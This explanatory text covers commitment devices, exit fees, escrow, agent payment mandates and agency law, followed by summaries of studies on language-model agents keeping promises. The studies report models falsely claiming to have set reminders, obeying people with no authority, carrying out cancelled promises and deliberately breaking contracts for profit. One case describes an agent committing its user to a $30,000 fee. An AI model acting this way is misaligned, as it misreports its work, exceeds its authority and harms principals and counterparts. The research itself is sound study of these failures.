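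The parties also have to estimate how much an exit would harm the supplier, and that amount can change. If the supplier has already spent €50 of its €80, it needs €70 in compensation to be as well off as if the company had stayed. With a fee of only €20, the company would still leave for the €60 offer, saving €20 while the supplier lost €50. The supplier could have finished the work for another €30, so paying €60 elsewhere wastes €30. A fee that rises as the supplier spends money prevents this, but the supplier has a reason to exaggerate its costs, because a higher fee can increase its profit. In the original example, a fee of €39 would raise the supplier's average profit to €25.70.

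The other side's exit fee needs the same care. If the owner of a hall can cancel a company's €550 booking for a €100 fee, and another customer offers €700 the day before the event, the owner gains €50 by cancelling. If losing the hall costs the company €2,000, the fee covers only a twentieth of that loss.

A company that agrees to a low exit fee gives up some of the bargaining strength that comes from a high cost of revoking. A supplier that would lower its price for a firm order has little reason to do so for one that the company can leave for €5. A higher fee can also lower the price that the company negotiates with a new supplier. Suppose the new supplier's cost is €50, and the two sides agree on a price halfway between that cost and the most the company would pay. With no exit fee, the company would pay up to €100, so they settle on €75. A €40 fee lowers that limit to €60, so they settle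 on €55.

The company then pays €95 in total instead of €75, but €40 of this goes to the original supplier, whose lost profit is only €20. A company that expected this could ask the original supplier for a lower price in return for agreeing to the higher fee. As with Schelling's bet on the price of a house, the fee works only if the new supplier knows about it and believes that the original supplier will not reduce it. If the fee is above €50, the new supplier cannot make an offer that the company would accept, and both miss a cheaper deal.

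## Escrow, signed mandates and contract law: how a software agent can bind its principal

An exit fee or any other promise restrains the company only if the hall's owner can enforce it. When the promise comes from software, the owner sees a message that reads "accepted" and has to judge whether it is backed by money, a signature, a court that will hold the company to it, or nothing.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that developers and governments could build around software agents. These include commitment devices, which enforce an agent's promises, and rollbacks, which void or undo what an agent has done. The two conflict whenever a rollback undoes something the counterpart was relying on. If the company can reverse its payment for the hall, the owner cannot safely turn other customers away.

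### Money in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds money until the conditions for paying it out are met. Suppose the company's agent puts the €550 for the hall into escrow. The owner can check with the third party that the money is there, but its value to the owner depends on who can release it. If the company can take it back at any time, the owner has little more than a tentative hold. If the owner can collect it at any time, the company has paid in advance. Escrow binds both sides when neither can move the money alone and the third party pays the owner after the event unless the hall was closed.

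Someone then has to decide whether the hall was closed. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft standard for contracts between software agents, gives this decision to a verifier, which applies a test that both sides agreed on when they signed. A separate "facilitator" holds the money and follows fixed rules, but must not judge the quality of the work. In the draft's example, the buyer locks up a price of 180 in a digital currency and the seller posts a bond of 18. If the work passes the test, the seller gets the price at once, but the bond stays locked for another hour in case someone proves fraud. A buyer who discovers fraud in that hour has to seek compensation from the bond, which covers only a tenth of the price.

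The draft's first version had no rule for a seller who missed the deadline, so the money in escrow could stay locked forever. It also fixed the web address of the test but not its contents. A dishonest buyer could replace the test after signing, run the new one and present the failure as proof of fraud. Sharma has corrected both faults, but the design is still an experiment. It is better suited to work that a program can check, such as a data file, than to a hall that may turn out to be cold or dirty.

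### Payments that cannot be reversed

The agent could instead send the owner an irreversible payment. This commitment is strong and easy to verify, but it binds only the company. Once the owner has the €550, the company has nothing left to withhold if the doors are locked on the day.

A smart contract can attach conditions to such a payment. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that transfers money when its conditions are met. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that promises a payment by publishing a smart contract, which the other agent can read and check. The other agent should also check that the contract already holds the money, since the company could empty an ordinary account before the payment falls due. The main limitation is that the program can act only on the data it receives. If payment depends on the state of a building, someone has to report that state,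 and both sides have to trust the report.

An irreversible payment also makes mistakes permanent. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent could misunderstand its user's preferences and commit money to a project the user does not support.

### Signed purchase mandates

The owner cannot tell from a payment alone whether the company wanted the agent to make it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence of what an agent's principal wanted. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

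An example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* shows how an agent can buy a pair of limited-edition sneakers while its user is away:

1. The user approves two "open" mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may do. One names the shoe and the shop. The other caps the payment at $200. Both expire after an hour.
2. The agent finds the shoe for $199, and the shop signs a statement of exactly what it is selling and on what terms.
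3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, which are mathematically tied to the shop's statement and to the user's open mandates.
4. The firm that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the cap and issues a one-purpose payment token. The shop checks the purchase against the list of permitted items and shops.

The user has to approve the open mandates on a screen run by ordinary software, without a language model. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions in what a model reads, so they treat every model as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent could still buy the wrong thing, but only within the limits the user signed.

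The shop learns from the mandate that the user authorised a purchase of this kind. It has not been paid yet, because a mandate only gives permission to pay. A signature does not make the sale final either, since the statement the shop signs in the example includes a 30-day right of return.

The firms that handle the payment receive the cap, but the shop does not unless it processes its own payments. The shop therefore cannot simply charge the full $200, but the agent cannot use the cap to prove that it cannot pay more.

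A mandate can fail if an agent uses one open mandate to buy from several shops at once. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent to present a second purchase until it has proof that the first was rejected, but compliance depends on the part of the agent's software that controls its signing key. Payment firms may reject overlapping purchases, though the protocol does not require them to.

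The user might also change their mind. The checks that AP2 lists for a merchant cover signatures, the shop's statement and the user's limits, but not whether the user has since withdrawn permission. The protocol recommends short expiry times, which reduce this problem but also restrict what the agent can do. An agent told to buy shoes when the price drops below $100 may need a mandate that lasts for months.

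### Records of the agreed terms

A mandate may establish what the agent bought but not whether the parties can cancel. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and a company called Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to record the terms of such deals. Before paying, an agent downloads the seller's terms and computes a "fingerprint", a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character of them. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the fingerprint is stored with the payment and each side keeps a copy of the terms. A seller who promised free cancellation therefore could not later substitute a version that rules it out.

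Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires a seller only to publish a file with the web address of its terms. The seller can also add the fingerprint, ask for the buyer's signature, or name a court or arbitrator. *The Standard* expects sellers to ask for signatures mainly on large or unusual deals.

The Legal Context Protocol does not lock up any money, and its record does not stop either side from breaking its promise. The American Arbitration Association states that the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. At the lowest level, the only evidence of consent is that the agent went ahead after finding the terms. The protocol's *Appendix E* acknowledges that no binding court decision has settled whether going ahead in this way binds the agent's principal.

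### Programs that reveal their own code

An agent could also show the other side how it makes decisions. This could help in the earlier announcement game, where the company and the owner each announce a demand of 70 and get 40, although each would get 50 if both stayed silent.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs can avoid this problem if they can read each other's code. Suppose the company submits a program that stays silent if the owner's program is identical to it and otherwise announces 70. If the owner submits the same program, both get 50. A side that switched to any other program would trigger the other's announcement and get at most 40, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

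The equilibrium is fragile, because a program with one extra space no longer counts as identical. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes more serious problems, such as a party being unable to inspect all of the code or the other side changing it after the inspection. Language models are also hard to inspect, because reading a model's billions of numerical settings does not reveal what it will do in a negotiation.

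A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, can at least give outsiders cryptographic proof of which program is running. According to Schlegel and Sun, the protection reduces the performance of Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than about 7%, but researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by observing their timing and use of memory. The proof also does not show whether the company will let the program finish. Chan and colleagues note that a user can defeat a commitment built into an agent by shutting the agent down. An owner who wants to be paid even if the agent is shut down needs money in escrow or a contract that a court will enforce.

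### Whether the acceptance binds the principal

A software agent is not a legal person, so its acceptance can bind only its principal, if anyone. In the United States, the main statute on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, "electronic agents" can form a contract with each other even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which can include an act carried out through a program. The principal therefore cannot escape a contract merely by pointing out that a computer made it. In 2024 the United Nations' trade-law commission adopted a model law on the same principle, which countries can choose to enact.

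These rules do not settle what happens when the agent goes beyond its instructions. For human agents, American courts distinguish actual authority, which is what the principal allowed, from apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority if the counterpart reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Suppose the company has paid for three halls that its agent booked from the company's email address. The owner of a fourth could reasonably rely on the agent, even if the company has secretly limited it to €500. An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. How far courts will apply this reasoning to software is still uncertain.

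The principal can usually revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, so a company that tells its agent "nobody can overrule you" can still overrule it tomorrow. But revocation does not cancel a contract the agent has already made, and a counterpart who has not heard about the revocation may still be able to rely on the agent's apparent authority. A company that switches off its agent should therefore also tell the owners it was negotiating with.

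Section 10 of the American act lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 tickets instead of 10, if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. A seller cannot remove this right in its terms, but it can prevent the right from arising by asking buyers to confirm their orders, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes before the seller relies on the order.

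The section covers only errors made by an individual, so it does not cover a mistake by the buyer's own software. If two programs make a bad deal with each other, the principal generally has to rely on the contract or the ordinary law of mistake, which gives little help when the other side had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

### A speaking slot in Davos

CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells a case first reported by the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman, a San Francisco start-up founder, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent succeeded, but the slot cost $30,000, which he could not afford. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. CBS News does not say whether Heyneman had to pay.

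Heyneman's agent did what he asked, at a price he would not have accepted. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq calls such purchases "misauthorized": the agent was genuine and the principal did delegate something to it, but the result was not what the principal meant to allow. The seller could argue that Heyneman had let the agent negotiate for him. Heyneman could reply that a $30,000 fee was so unusual that the seller should have checked with him first. Section 10 would not help him, because he did not make the error himself while using the seller's software.

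A signing limit would have been better protection. In an example from the Legal Context Protocol, an agent tries to accept an annual commitment of $25,000, above its limit. The software sends the terms to a human, and the agent signs only after the human approves. A cap on payments alone would have stopped the agent from paying $30,000, but the agent could still have agreed to the fee by email and left its user with a debt.

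A price limit doesn't settle the other terms of a purchase. PYMNTS gives the example of an agent that has to book a vacation for under $3,000 and accepts a nonrefundable fare to stay within the budget. The user has approved the amount but not the loss of the right to cancel. Some retailers leave that risk with the customer. Target, for instance, treats an agent's choices as the customer's own.

### Withdrawal rights and card disputes

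In the European Union, a consumer can often undo a purchase even if their agent had full authority to make it. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made at a distance, without giving a reason. A consumer whose agent bought sneakers online could normally return them, whatever mandate the agent had signed.

The directive's right to withdraw has exceptions, including goods made to the customer's specifications and hotel rooms, car hire, catering and leisure services booked for a particular date. According to its preamble, a business sets aside capacity for such bookings and may struggle to fill it if the customer withdraws. Lawmakers therefore removed the right where the seller relies most on the customer's answer. The company booking a hall for its staff could not use the right in any case, because it is not a consumer.

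The method of payment also affects how firmly a buyer is bound. A law firm's alert on Mondaq sets out the American rules:

- **Credit cards.** A payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. But a consumer can still dispute goods or services that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.
- **Electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account.** If the consumer gave the agent their credentials, the law presumes that its payments were authorised, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. This changes once the consumer tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission.
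- **Wire transfers and commercial payment orders.** If the bank follows a reasonable security procedure that the customer agreed to, and acts in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

The merchant usually bears the loss when a consumer wins a card dispute. According to the alert, a customer who simply dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to describe the problem as a faulty delivery. A merchant that loses many disputes may also face penalties or lose its ability to take cards. A hall owner therefore has good reason to prefer a wire transfer to a card payment, and might charge less to a customer who pays by wire.

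Visa and Mastercard have begun to issue rules and guidance for purchases by agents. According to the alert, Visa requires firms that offer such payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits the user has set and keep records. These rules make it easier to establish what the user allowed, but they do not prevent a customer from suing the firm whose agent exceeded its instructions.

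### What a right to undo costs

Chan and colleagues see rollbacks as useful when agents malfunction or attackers hijack them. They expect merchants to resist rollbacks because demand would be harder to predict if customers could undo their orders. How much a rollback costs the company depends on how often it can use one.

Suppose another customer offers the owner €520 for the hall in a payment that cannot be reversed. If the owner chooses the company instead and the company reverses its payment, it will be too late to find anyone else. With a probability q of reversal, the owner needs a price of

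520/(1 − q).

| The company can reverse the payment | Chance of reversal | Price the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | €520 |
| If someone hijacked its agent | 1% | €525 |
| If someone hijacked its agent or the agent misread its instructions | 5% | €547 |
| For any reason | 15% | €612 |

Protection against hijacking adds only €5 to the price, and without it the company could lose the whole payment on a hall it never wanted. The right to reverse for any reason adds far more and pushes the price above €600, the most the company would pay, so it loses the hall.

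But the owner cannot inspect the company's agent, so the company could blame a hijacking whenever it regretted a booking. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could agree to reverse a transaction if an independent third party finds that one agent manipulated the other. This rule could make the owner more willing to deal, because it would also protect the owner's agent.

Another safeguard is to let only the principal file a binding dispute and to charge a fee for filing. IETF's *ADRP* (2026), an individual draft with no official standing, does both. An agent can flag a problem, but the flag lapses unless its principal confirms it in time. The outcome of a dispute determines whether the escrow releases the money, refunds it or splits it. An agent that misreads a message therefore cannot take back its principal's money by itself.

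Rollbacks can also make mistakes more common. A company that can always get its money back has less reason to supervise its agent, and the agent's developer has less reason to build in checks. If reversals for hijacking and misread instructions rose from 5% to 10% as a result, the price the owner needs would rise from €547 to €578. Chan and colleagues propose insurance terms as a remedy, such as making the user pay a premium or a share of each loss.

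Insurance could also protect the company without reversing the payment. If the agent books the wrong hall, an insurer could compensate the company while the owner keeps the money. The owner could then rely fully on the booking and might charge €520, the price it would accept for a final payment. American Express has announced that it will protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by the errors of certain AI agents. Merchants can count on the sale if American Express covers the loss itself, but if it takes the money back from them, the protection works like any other card dispute.

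## Whether language-model agents keep their commitments

Courts and escrow can make the company pay if its agent breaks a promise, but the owner of the hall would rather the agent kept it. An agent that writes "I'll confirm on Friday" may have no way of acting on Friday. It may forget the promise, or drop it because someone with no right to cancel it told the agent to. It may also conclude that breaking the promise is worthwhile. Researchers have tested language models for each of these failures.

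### Promises the agent cannot carry out

A chatbot normally runs only when someone sends it a message. Unless it has a scheduler, a tool that starts it again at a set time, it cannot act later by itself, and any promise to do so is empty from the start. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make such promises in *Empty Commitments*, using 293 requests for later action, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and five setups. One had no tools and another had only basic ones, such as a clock. The other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff.

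In one test, four fairly small models that anyone can download (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) had no tools and no information about what they could do later. They failed in 45.9% of their replies. In 37.2% they promised something impossible, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they had not, such as setting a reminder. Qwen failed least often, at 35.5%, and Ministral most often, at 59.7%. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies, and usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted.

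GPT-6.1 Sol also classified all the replies, including its own. When Tang and colleagues compared its labels with those of human readers, they found that it sometimes mistook an honest refusal or a question for a failure. Even allowing for every such mistake, the four smaller models failed at least 31.5% of the time. The failure rate also depends on the choice of requests, just over half of which came from templates written for the study. On requests taken from real commands to voice assistants, the smaller models failed 26.2% of the time.

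A scheduler cut their failure rate to 14.8%, but the models did not always use it. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, Tang and colleagues found that the smaller models made 7.6% of their feasible promises without the tool call needed to keep them, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. When given a memory tool, the smaller models falsely claimed to have saved a preference in about one reply in ten.

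The table compares three remedies for the smaller models. The last column gives the percentage-point increase in how often the models refused requests they could have carried out.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Extra refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Tell the model what it can do after the conversation | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 |
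| Also tell it which tool to use, and forbid promises without a tool call | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite faulty ones | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 |

Checking and rewriting worked best. This method replaces a promise such as "I'll confirm on Friday" with an admission that the agent has arranged nothing. It does not make the agent keep more promises, but it still helps the owner, who now knows not to turn other customers away.

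### Promises the agent forgets

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, studies promises that the agent could keep. A team shares an assistant in a workplace chat. One member, Alice, asks it to book a room once the meeting's agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Other messages follow, and in most episodes one of them is about Alice's request. The assistant later receives an automatic notice that the agenda is final, and it should then book the room unless someone with the right to cancel the request has done so.

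The full set has 1,440 scripted episodes covering eight kinds of task. Wei and colleagues used two of these kinds to adjust their instructions and reported results for the 1,080 episodes in the other six. They tested six models, mostly without the extended reasoning that many models can do before they answer. The table gives the results when the assistant had no written policy on cancellations.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Carried out a promise after a valid cancellation | Dropped a promise, without asking, on the word of someone with no right to cancel |
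|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 32% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8% | 67% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 53% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

The first column is the closest measure of how often the models forgot, but it also counts some other failures. One of the six tasks was to post an announcement, and the request left out the text. Llama, Qwen3.8 27B and GPT-6.1 Sol tended to ask for the text instead of posting, which counted as dropping the promise. This could explain all of GPT-6.1 Sol's 17%, which is one task in six. Llama's failures look more like forgetting. In episodes where someone commented on the request, Llama's odds of dropping the promise were about 15 times as high when the notice came after twenty steps as when it came after one.

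The smaller Qwen and Gemma models rarely dropped a promise that was still open, but they often carried out promises that had been cancelled. When Alice herself told Qwen3.5 9B not to book the room, it typically replied that it understood, but it still booked the room in 69% of runs. An agent with this fault might send a deposit to the owner of a hall after the owner had told it not to. With extended reasoning, Qwen3.5 9B carried out cancelled promises in 33% of runs instead of 67%, and Gemma did so in 9% instead of 53%.

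### Promises the wrong person cancels

Wei and colleagues hold that a promise belongs to the person who received it. If an assistant promises Alice a room, she can cancel the promise, and so can anyone she names or the employer's policy authorises. Seniority alone doesn't give her manager that right. If a colleague says Alice no longer needs the room, the assistant should check with her.

The more capable models remembered cancellations well but accepted them too readily. When a colleague with no authority told them directly not to book the room, Qwen3.8 27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. When Alice's manager told them, they dropped it in 97% and 100% of runs respectively, although whether a manager may cancel is debatable without a policy. GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful with indirect messages. When a colleague only hinted that the team might not need the room, it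 checked with Alice in 92% of runs, which is why its average in the table is much lower than 83%.

Most models also went ahead with a cancelled promise when a bystander told them to. After Alice had cancelled and a colleague had written "go ahead with it after all", five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction in 67% to 100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

A one-paragraph policy stating who could cancel a promise and telling the assistant to check with Alice otherwise corrected much of this in the larger models. The rate of wrongly dropped promises fell from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8 27B and from 28% to 1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the policy did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 49% of runs with the policy, compared with 21% without it. The policy also hardly changed how often models dropped promises that nobody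 had cancelled, and those rates still ranged from 6% to 67%.

### A ledger of promises

A model that loses track of a cancellation needs a record of it. Wei and colleagues first supplied a record that listed who was owed each promise but left out cancellations. With this record, Gemma carried out cancelled promises in 74% of runs, up from 53%, probably because the record still listed them as open.

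They then had five of the models keep their own ledgers, leaving out GPT-6.1 Sol because it never carried out a cancelled promise. Each model recorded its promises, whom it had made them to, whether they were open, released, done or on hold, and who had caused each change. It saw its ledger again after every message. Qwen3.5 9B's rate of carrying out cancelled promises fell from 67% to 6%, Gemma's from 53% to 4%, and GPT-6 Luna's from 21% to zero. Llama filled in its ledger but often ignored it.

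Without the policy, however, the models in 42% to 85% of runs also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel. They then followed these false entries, so they wrongly dropped more promises than before. The ledger and the policy worked best together. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both, up from 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, too little to rule out chance.

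The experiment concerned promises between colleagues. An agent that deals with outsiders also needs to distinguish being told not to keep a promise from being released from it. Suppose the company's agent has promised the hall's owner a deposit, and the manager tells it not to pay. The agent should normally obey, but only the owner can release the company from the promise. If the ledger lists the deposit as "released", the company may forget that it still owes the money. The agent should mark the deposit "on hold" and tell the owner, who can then decide whether to keep the date free.

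### Breaking a contract because it pays

An agent that remembers its promise and can keep it may still decide not to. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated catering contract. Over 11 weeks, the customer makes six payments and the caterer makes five deliveries. Nobody enforces the contract, and the parties cannot talk or renegotiate after signing. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and were told to earn as much as possible.

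To study contract performance separately from negotiation, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and scripted counterparts. One counterpart kept to the contract until the model broke it. The models broke their contracts with it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once it had all the food. It averaged 366 points in that role, compared with 344 for a program that kept its side of the contract as long as the caterer did.

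As caterers, Claude Opus 5 broke 42% of contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 16%. The rule-following program broke only 3% of the same contracts, and the models did not become more reliable when the terms were easier to meet. Some of the models' breaches may still have been unavoidable, because ingredients could spoil, rise in price or fail to arrive. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of caterers' breaches as deliberate.

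These agents did what their instructions rewarded. They had no reputation to protect and no further business with the other side, so a customer who had received the last delivery gained nothing by paying for it. When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both instructions, however, customers lost most of what they had gained by cheating, and caterers earned much less than the rule-following program.

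The models also signed contracts that were hard to keep. In a separate set of 162 negotiations, they reached 159 agreements, but nearly a quarter of these had more than a 5% chance of failing even if both sides tried to comply. The models included terms for a missed delivery, such as a deduction from the next payment, only when prompted, and adding them did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

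### Contracts that a program or a judge enforces

If agents break promises when they gain by it, enforcement should help. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of enforcement in a board game. Two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching color for each square they enter. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left.

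The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep those promises. Without a contract, they failed to make 32% of the promised payments on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 30B. These rates include cases where a player had run out of chips.

In other games, the players could negotiate a binding contract before their first move. In one version, a program listed the squares each player had agreed to pay for and transferred the chips automatically. In another, the contract was the negotiation itself, and a separate language model acted as judge. It reread the conversation at each turn and decided whether the move was covered. Wyse and colleagues found a large difference on boards where neither player could finish alone:

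| Type of agreement | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract enforced by a program | 79% |
| Contract interpreted by a judge | 46% |

Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, so bad judgments do not seem to explain the poor result with it. Under both kinds of contract, the players covered about 2.6 squares per game on average but needed four between them, so they still had to trade. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game with the program but only 1.4 with the judge. Players who refused a deal under a judged contract nearly always gave the contract as a reason, even though it was not enough to get them to the goal. An agent with a loosely worded contract for a hall might similarly assume that it includes the kitchen and never ask.

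The program improved results by no longer letting the models decide whether to pay, so the improvement isn't evidence that they became more willing to keep promises. The six models were also fairly old, and most played each board only once under each type of contract. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports higher returns for trial-and-error learning agents, which are not language models, when the simulated environment enforces any plan they all accept.

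Where only one player needed help, contracts enforced by the program raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player did better when the contract was about sharing points and it made a take-it-or-leave-it demand, receiving an average of 7.4 points more than it gave away. It could finish without a deal, so its threat to refuse one was believable. The agents in the PRESENT experiments, by contrast, gained little from calling a flexible figure fixed.

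### Limits on rounds and losses

A principal can also restrict what its agent may agree to. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how high demand would be. If they didn't reach a deal within ten rounds, both got nothing. In the main experiment, 98.9% of pairs agreed, after an average of about three rounds.

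Liang and Xu told every agent to reject any deal that would lose money for its principal. When the most capable models negotiated with copies of themselves, they never broke this rule. The middle group broke it in 0.6% of negotiations and the weakest group in 19.2%. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, did worst, with one side losing money in 36% of its negotiations. In most of these errors, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A limit written only in the instructions is therefore unreliable for weak models. Liang and Xu recommend having a separate program check the profit before an agent can accept a deal, but they did not test this.

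They also recommend limiting the number of rounds to prevent delay. Their experiment is little help in choosing the limit, because every negotiation had the same one. They conjecture that round limits and profit checks could also serve as commitments, and so improve the terms as well as prevent delay and losses.

Earlier results suggest that a check that blocks only losses gives the company little bargaining power, because a sensible owner already expects the company to refuse any price above €600, which is what the hall is worth to it. A check that blocked any price above €560 could bring the price down, but it would also block some worthwhile deals, just as a seller's minimum price does. An agent that must leave after its second offer can truthfully call that offer final. Both limits work only if the owner knows about them and believes that the manager will not lift them.

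Liang and Xu did find that one published instruction strongly affected the terms. They told both agents how quickly a deal lost value for each side as the rounds passed. Buyers received 40% of the gains when the deal lost value much faster for them than for the seller, and 71% when it lost value much faster for the seller. The experimenters vouched for both rates of loss. An owner would have less reason to believe a company's agent that merely announced it was in no hurry.

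### What the owner can infer about an agent

The owner of a hall cannot use any of these percentages as the chance that the company's agent will pay. The experiments used scripted messages, invented contracts and particular versions of models, and nobody has shown that the rates hold in real business. Knowing which model the agent uses would not be enough either, because the owner normally cannot see the agent's instructions. In the catering game, changing the instructions reduced the share of contracts that the same three models broke from as much as 90% to no more than about 13%.

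The rates can still show how much trust might be worth. Suppose another customer would pay the owner €520 in advance, while the company's agent wants to pay half the price before the event and half afterwards. If the agent withholds the second half with probability w, and the owner has no practical way to collect it, the owner needs a price of

520/(1 − w/2).

This is about €556 if w is 13%, but about €945 if w is 90%, far more than the €600 the company would pay. The company gets the hall only if the owner thinks w is below about 27%. An honest agent that cannot prove its honesty may therefore lose the booking because of what the owner has seen other agents do. If the agent pays the whole price into escrow before the event, the owner can accept €520 without judging the agent's character.

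## Weighing commitment value against option value

While the hall's owner decides whether to trust the company, the company must decide whether binding itself is worth the lost flexibility. In the duopoly, once demand is uncertain, we can calculate both the benefit of commitment and the value of the flexibility it gives up.

### A duopoly with uncertain demand

Let the price be A minus the two firms' combined output. Demand, A, is m + s or m − s with equal probability, so it has mean m and standard deviation s. The rival learns A before choosing its output. The first firm can commit to an output before it learns A, or wait and then choose at the same time as the rival.

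If the first firm commits to q₁, the rival replies with (A − q₁)/2 and the first firm earns

q₁ × (A − q₁)/2.

On average this is q₁ × (m − q₁)/2, which is highest when q₁ is m/2. Committing therefore earns m²/8, whatever the value of s. If the firm waits, both firms make A/3 and earn A²/9. The average of A² is m² + s², so waiting earns

(m² + s²)/9.

Committing is better when s is below m/√8, or about 35% of m. With m at 120, the limit is about 42.

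| | Profit if demand is low | Profit if demand is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 40, commit | 600 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| s = 40, wait | 711 | 2,844 | 1,778 |
| s = 50, commit | 300 | 3,300 | 1,800 |
| s = 50, wait | 544 | 3,211 | 1,878 |

The difference between the two averages is m²/72 − s²/9. The first term is the commitment value, which is 200, as in the duopoly without uncertainty. The second is the option value, which is 178 when s is 40 and 278 when s is 50. The option value grows with the square of s, so doubling the uncertainty quadruples it.

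A firm with no rival would gain more from waiting. Its option value would be s²/4, or 400 when s is 40. A rival that also adjusts to demand takes part of that gain, so an agent that calculates option value as if its principal had no rival will wait too often.

Spencer and Brander (1992) compared the same two motives in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*. According to Ruble (*The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, 2016), they found that a leader should give up its first move when demand is volatile enough. In Ruble's own example, costs are uncertain instead of demand, but the two payoffs, 1/32 and (1 + 4a²)/36, are the formulas above with m = ½ and s = a.

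### When the rival can also commit

If both firms can commit early, the outcome depends on how they commit. *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly* (Dewit and Leahy, 2006) distinguishes between two ways. A firm can buy a finished factory, which fixes its capacity at once, or start building one, which reveals that it is investing early but leaves the final size open.

In the duopoly, if a firm can fix its output immediately and s is below 42, one firm commits to 60 and the other waits. The second firm gains nothing by binding itself too, because the first can no longer react. Maggi (1996), in *Endogenous Leadership in a New Market*, found this pattern under fairly general conditions, even between identical firms.

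The result is different if the firms first reveal whether they will commit early and then choose their outputs. These are the average profits when s is 40, with the first firm's listed first.

| | Rival commits early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| First firm commits early | 1,600 and 1,600 | 1,800 and 1,300 |
| First firm waits | 1,300 and 1,800 | 1,778 and 1,778 |

Each firm earns more by committing early whatever the other does, so both commit and earn 178 less than if both had waited. When s is 50, a firm does best to copy its rival, and when s is above about 53, both wait. Dewit and Leahy likewise find that firms in this position either all invest early or all wait. They describe early investment here as mainly defensive and cite the chemical company Kerr-McGee, which announced its investment plans before its rival Du Pont had finished expanding, forcing Du Pont to revise its planned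 capacity.

Research on real options, which are rights to invest later, extends the problem to firms that can act at any time. A firm with no rivals should usually wait until a project is worth well over its cost. If the interest rate is 4% and the project's value has no trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year, the firm should wait until the value is twice the cost.

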